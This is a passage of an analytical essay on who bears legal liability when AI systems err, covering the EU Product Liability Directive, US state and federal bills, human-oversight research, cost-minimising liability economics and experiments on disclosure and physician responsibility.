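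A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's labelling and instructions, design, reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A warning is therefore one piece of evidence about safety, not a defence in itself. Labelling a reading "85% confident" might lower the safety a doctor is entitled to expect from it. But if the developer could foresee that busy doctors would treat 85% as an all-clear, a court could count that against the developer.

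Under the directive, if a defective product and a third party's conduct both cause an injury, the third party's conduct does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person. Suppose the hospital's patient loses €1 million, and a court finds the doctor and hospital 70% to blame and the developer 30%. With several liability, as in some American states, the developer would owe €300,000. Under the directive, if the software was defective, the developer would owe the full €1 million and could then seek a contribution from the others under national law. So a disclosure that made the doctor look careless would not reduce the patient's award.

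Under the same rule, Tesla, as the manufacturer of a defective car, would have owed the bystanders their whole loss instead of a third of it.

The injured person's own fault can still reduce or eliminate the damages. A disclosure therefore matters most when the person who saw it is also the one hurt, as with the doctor who scanned her own head and went home. The directive does not specify how much fault reduces damages or whether ignoring a confidence score counts as fault, so national courts will have to decide.

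The directive bars any contract term that limits or excludes a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, so Microsoft's $10 cap would not apply to a covered injury. But a cap in the hospital's licence might still limit what the hospital could recover from the developer, because the ban protects only the injured person.

The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss or harm to reputation, so neither Jake Moffatt's expensive ticket nor the false accusation against Mark Walters would qualify. It also excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

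Wrong advice is a harder case. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the correct time was two to five minutes. The EU's highest court held that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product under the previous directive. A chatbot developer could argue that a wrong answer about a drug is likewise bad information rather than defective software. The injured person could reply that the software generated the answer, so the error came from the product's design.

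The directive takes effect through national laws, which EU countries must have in force by 9 December 2026. These laws may not offer more or less protection than the directive does, with a few exceptions. For example, a country can make developers liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

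### American statutes and bills

BCLP's *California turns to the use of AI in healthcare* explains that under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to send patients clinical information must disclose this and explain how to reach a human. Patients learn from the disclaimer that AI generated the message, but not how likely the message is to be right. The contact instructions may be more useful because they give patients a safer alternative.

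Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt from the disclosure requirement. The law treats human review as a substitute for disclosure to the patient. If a tired nurse approves a wrong message after a glance, the patient receives it without a careful check or a disclosure that might have prompted doubt.

A second California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence after an injury that the system "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). This applies to the hospital and the doctor as well as the developer.

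AB 316 bars developers from blaming the software itself, but it does not prevent them from relying on a disclosure. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists evidence of other people's comparative fault among the remaining arguments. For example, a developer could argue that a doctor was at fault because she sent a patient home after seeing the software's 85% confidence score.

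A 2025 New York bill, S7263, would make companies liable when their chatbots give advice that only certain licensed professionals may give. A company could not avoid liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot. The bill addresses notices about what the user is talking to, so a company might still argue that a specific warning about a particular answer should count in its defense.

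Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law over defective designs and inadequate warnings. A disclosure would still be relevant to a warning claim, as it is under state law, but would not automatically defeat a design claim.

Disclosure has a different role in federal medical law, where it can help exempt software from regulation as a medical device. Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has been exempt if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on the software. A bare "85% confident" would not meet that condition because it gives no reasons. The scan reader could not qualify even with a full explanation, since the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. The Food and Drug Administration revised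 its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but guidance cannot change that exclusion.

### Whether people can do the job

Most of these rules assume that a person with the right information can catch a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies and argued that this assumption is usually false. People follow wrong advice and reject good advice, and the freedom to override an algorithm can make decisions worse. American judges, for example, have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in jail. Green traces the difficulty to the contradiction of asking staff to find errors in algorithms that agencies adopted for predicting better than those same staff.

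Green's second objection is that an agency can praise an algorithm when it works and blame the operator when it fails. After Robert Williams's arrest, the companies behind the face-recognition system blamed the investigators, whose work Detroit's police chief called "sloppy". Yet the chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors, not the detectives, had chosen to use it.

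The evidence for the first objection is mixed. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people improved on the AI only where it was unsure, so they may oversee selected cases well even if they would do poorly at checking every case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing oversight, similarly ties successful oversight to whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can recognise them and whether the available interventions work.

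Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an essay in a Harvard law journal's online digest, argues that a regulator who requires a task people cannot reliably perform is in effect "mandating a breach of duty". The overseer becomes a "liability sponge", in the position that Elish called a moral crumple zone. Htin tests the idea with a formula that American judges sometimes use, under which a person is negligent if

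B < P × L

B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a second reading costs $200 and would prevent a $1 million injury in 12 of every 100 scans marked "85% confident". P × L is then 0.12 × $1 million, or $120,000, which is more than the $200 burden, so a hospital that refuses to pay for the reading is negligent. But Htin argues that if the software detects patterns no human can see, the burden of checking it "effectively approaches infinity".

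That last step weakens Htin's claim, because the formula excuses the doctor when B is enormous. The AI Act also places its oversight duties on the developer and the hospital, so if nobody could have caught the error, they may be the ones who broke the rules. The danger for the doctor is that a court or an employer will see her approval on the record and assume she could have done better.

Htin would keep human oversight but make companies prove that it can work. Deployers would have to train staff on how the AI fails, choose systems that show when they are working outside the range of their training data and, in some settings, have people record their own judgment before seeing the system's output. Developers would have to prove that their systems were robust by following a recognised technical standard. After an unexplained injury, courts would presume that a developer without such proof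 was negligent. Showing the user how uncertain a system is would be part of the deployer's duty of care, but would not necessarily shift the blame.

### Disclosure as evidence

Disclosure duties can help a court work out why a doctor missed an error, even if they do little to help her catch one. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely proves automation bias, but that experts could examine the information the overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. Without such logs, the main evidence might be the doctor's signature. If a hospital's logs showed that its doctors approved most scans within five seconds, a patient could argue that the hospital had never given them time to check.

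The Product Liability Directive makes such records more valuable. A patient with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. If a developer left the missed small bleeds out of its instructions, that breach of Article 13 could therefore help the patient win. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

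For the scan reader, though, the directive applies about 20 months before the AI Act's duties do. A patient injured in 2027 could ask for the developer's records but could not yet rely on a breach of Article 13. The AI Act's record-keeping rule is also weak. Hospitals must keep logs for at least six months, but the directive gives patients three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was liable. Unless another law required it to keep the logs longer, a hospital could lawfully delete them before the patient sued.

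## Whether moving liability to users would reduce errors

Liability also affects what people do before an injury happens. A doctor who expects to pay for a missed bleed has a reason to check the scan more carefully, but a developer who expects the doctor to pay has less reason to improve its software. Economists therefore judge a liability rule by the losses it prevents and the cost of preventing them.

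### Who can prevent a loss most cheaply

The B < P × L test for negligence has applied from the start to people claiming damages as well as to those paying them. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a row of barges broke loose in New York harbour after men from a tug adjusted the ropes. A tanker's propeller made a hole in one barge, which sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak because the owner's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand ruled that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and could recover only two-thirds of the losses from the sinking.

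The legal scholar Guido Calabresi later wrote of the "least-cost avoider", the party who can avoid an accident most cheaply. As Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, this idea assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone. With AI, the developer and the user can usually both reduce the risk, and neither can eliminate it. The aim is then to minimise

x + y + p(x, y) × h

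Here x is what the developer spends on care, y is what the user spends, p is the probability of an accident given both, and h is the harm.

Users would have no financial reason to check the AI's answers if the developer had to compensate them in full whatever they did, and the developer would have no financial reason to improve the answers if users bore every loss. Shavell shows that comparative fault can lead both sides to take the right amount of care. The developer meets its standard of care to avoid paying, so the user bears the remaining losses and has a reason to check. But this works only if courts set the right standards, which generally requires knowing how each side's care affects the probability of a loss.

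The order of actions also matters, because the developer acts first and the user responds. Shavell (1982), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, found that liability rules work well when they lead the second party to take proper care if and only if the first has done so. A developer that skimps on testing should therefore not be able to count on careful users to make up for it.

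### A million answers

Suppose an AI system gives a million answers a year, and its errors cause 100 losses of $50,000 each, or $5 million in total. If checking an answer costs the user $3, and checking every answer would prevent half of the losses, users would spend $3 million to save $2.5 million.

Now suppose the system displays a confidence score, and 80% of the losses come from the least certain 10% of answers. Checking only those answers would cost $300,000 and save $2 million. Suppose also that the developer could spend $1 million to halve the losses at every confidence level.

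| Who takes care | Cost of care | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Users check every answer | $3.0 million | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Users check the least certain 10% | $0.3 million | $3.0 million | $3.3 million |
| Developer improves the system | $1.0 million | $2.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Developer improves it and users check the least certain 10% | $1.3 million | $1.5 million | $2.8 million |

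Users are the cheaper avoiders here, at $3.3 million compared with $3.5 million for the developer. But a rule that put the whole loss on users would waste $500,000 a year, because costs are lowest when both take care.

The case for giving users a duty to check depends on how informative the score is. A check that costs $3 and prevents half of the losses is worthwhile only when an answer's expected loss is above $6. The average expected loss is $5 per answer. With the informative score, it is $40 for the tenth of answers rated least certain and about $1.11 for the rest, so only that tenth is worth checking. If the score were useless, the tenth rated least certain would cause only 10% of the losses, and checking it would cost $300,000 to save $250,000.

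The case also depends on whether users can catch the errors. With the informative score, checking would cover its cost only if users prevented at least 7.5% of the losses among the answers they check. Someone who can look up a drug dose should easily manage this, but a tired doctor rereading an ambiguous scan might not.

Current rules can fail to assign liability in the least costly way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a party that faces no liability will invest too little in prevention, and that the person who approves an AI's last step often faces liability when the designer of the part that failed does not. A 2026 Colorado law, described in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), tries to keep both developers and deployers exposed to liability by dividing it according to their relative fault. This division applies only to discrimination claims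 over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced.

### Telling doctors that they are responsible

Moving liability to users reduces errors only if it improves their decisions. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. In each case, they gave a diagnosis, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnosis if the advice disagreed with it.

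Before starting, the physicians read a statement about how responsibility was divided between them and the AI's developers. One group had full responsibility and another shared it equally. A "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. A control group received none of this.

| | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
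| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Giving physicians full responsibility made almost no difference to their accuracy, but the groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 10. The group that shared responsibility equally was less accurate, which could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was significantly larger than the control group's. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have made these physicians less careful, although they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

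The dynamic group's improvement of 12.5 points is statistically significant, but it is weak evidence for moving liability because the reminder may have worked simply by prompting physicians to reconsider at the right moment. A hospital could display such a reminder without changing who is liable for mistakes. Physicians who saw it every day might also start to ignore it.

The physicians faced no real patients or lawsuits, so the experiment cannot show how they would respond to the threat of damages. The confidence figures also depend on treating a seven-point scale as if it measured probability, with 7 meaning certainty. The result still casts doubt on whether doctors would catch more errors if they were told that they alone were responsible.

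### Choosing between reliable and unreliable systems

Users can also avoid losses by choosing a better system. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how much disclosure helps them choose. In the study, 330 people made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Reliable systems were right 90% of the time and unreliable ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were unreliable, depending on the group.

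Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy in outside tests. This was partial disclosure, because a third of the unreliable systems did well in those tests but failed in use because their training data was poor. A final group chose from a market with nine unreliable systems and one good one. They saw data quality as well, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

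| Unreliable systems | Chance that a system with a high test score was reliable | Extra correct decisions per ten with partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 of 10 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 25% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

Partial disclosure did not significantly change how often people used AI. It helped because they chose better systems when they used it. In the worst market, a high score was still a poor reason to trust a system, yet participants without full disclosure let AI make about a third of their decisions. In that market, people made about three more correct decisions per ten with full disclosure than with none. Even so, they used AI for only 58% of decisions, although they could have picked a system that was right 90% of the time.

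Participants earned money for each correct decision, so they already had the kind of incentive that liability is meant to create. They also learned after each decision whether it was right. Without disclosure, they still used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. This is good evidence that making people pay for errors is a poor substitute for telling them which systems are reliable. However, the labels described whole systems, so the experiment does not test confidence scores on individual answers. The researchers also set the labels, whereas real sellers have reasons to publish favourable results and hide the rest.

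### What advisers do after a warning

Disclosure can change the behaviour of the person making it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied advisers with a conflict of interest, meaning that they gained from giving bad advice. Students estimated the value of coins in six jars, which they saw briefly from about three feet away. Advisers, who could examine the jars closely, suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate and others when it was too high. In one group, a note under the advice disclosed that the adviser gained from a high estimate. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain gives the full results in his dissertation:

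| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice $4 higher on average. Estimators discounted it more, but not by enough to offset the increase, and their errors grew. Cain and colleagues suggest the advice may have risen because advisers exaggerate to counter the scepticism they expect, or because they feel free to mislead someone who "has been warned".

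The harm to estimators is harder to interpret because people tended to undervalue the jars. With disclosure, their average estimate was almost exactly right, but individual estimates were more scattered. In a later experiment with house prices, which people estimated more accurately, disclosure again made advice more biased. Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 with it.

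In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated the house-price experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) and also found more biased advice after disclosure. Both studies found little or no clear effect on the accuracy of the people receiving the advice. When Sah combined the two studies, however, she found that recipients earned less with disclosure.

Other experiments found that disclosure improved advice. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, attributes the difference partly to professional norms. In her studies, disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought clients came first and increased it where they thought self-interest was normal. *Nothing to Declare* reports that disclosure can also help when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. By analogy, a developer that had to publish its error rate might improve its system so that it could publish a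 lower one.

Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found that disclosure reduced bias when people could punish bad advisers. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that punishment in that experiment was certain once someone chose it, and that the bad advice was plainly dishonest. Cain was defending his own findings, but the objection is fair. It matters for AI because a developer rarely knows that a particular answer is wrong, so users would find it hard to prove bad faith. If a disclosure also protected the developer from liability, it would remove the threat of punishment that seems to have made disclosure reduce bias.

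These studies are indirect evidence about AI companies because they tested individual advisers who disclosed a motive, not businesses that disclosed a chance of error. The people who set a company's testing budget can still feel guilty or excused, even though its software cannot.

### Why developers might understate confidence

A rule that protected developers when stated confidence was low would reward them for being less informative. If the law excused errors in any answer marked 60% or lower, the developer of the system with a million answers could mark all of them "60%" and pay nothing. Users could no longer identify the least certain tenth, so they would have to check everything, at a total cost of $5.5 million, or check nothing and lose $5 million. If the developer had reported confidence honestly, users could have checked only that tenth, at a total cost of $3.3 million.

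Developers have a commercial reason to avoid hedging, since first-person hedges made people in Kim and colleagues' experiment less willing to use the system. But a developer could keep its customers and still limit its liability by giving fluent, assertive answers with a low confidence score in small print. Hospitals that test products before buying them might notice the mismatch, but most chatbot users would not.

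One remedy is a fee based on a scoring rule, a formula that makes honesty the best policy. The Brier score works this way. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the developer displays c, the expected penalty is

F × [p(1 − p) + (c − p)²]

F is the size of the fee. The developer controls only the second term, which is zero when the stated confidence, c, equals the actual probability that the answer is correct, p. Marking a 90% answer as "60%" adds 0.09 × F to the expected fee. If the lower score also saved the developer $5 in expected liability, F would have to be above about $56 for the developer to lose money by understating its confidence. Even then, a developer could gain by marking a 62% answer as "60%", so liability protection that changed gradually with the score would be harder to exploit than a sharp cutoff.

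Independent audits could also expose understatement. Among 200 answers marked "85%", an auditor would expect about 170 to be right. If 190 were right, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Auditors would also have to check whether the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, since calibration alone does not ensure that. For both checks, they would need to know which answers were right, which is easier for scans with follow-up records than for private conversations.

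Courts or legislatures could combine these ideas by protecting a developer only if its scores had passed such an audit. If only 70 of every 100 answers marked "85%" were right, there would be 30 errors, 15 more than disclosed, and the developer could owe half of each resulting loss. Understatement needs a different penalty because there would be fewer errors than disclosed, leaving an injured person no excess to claim for. The developer could instead lose the protection and face ordinary liability.

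The developer often holds the records needed for either test. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that missing evidence is not neutral when the developer or deployer controlled the logging, so a court could refuse to protect a developer that kept no record of how its scores performed. It also argues that a user's share of fault should depend on whether she could exercise meaningful judgment, and a doctor with thirty seconds per scan could not.
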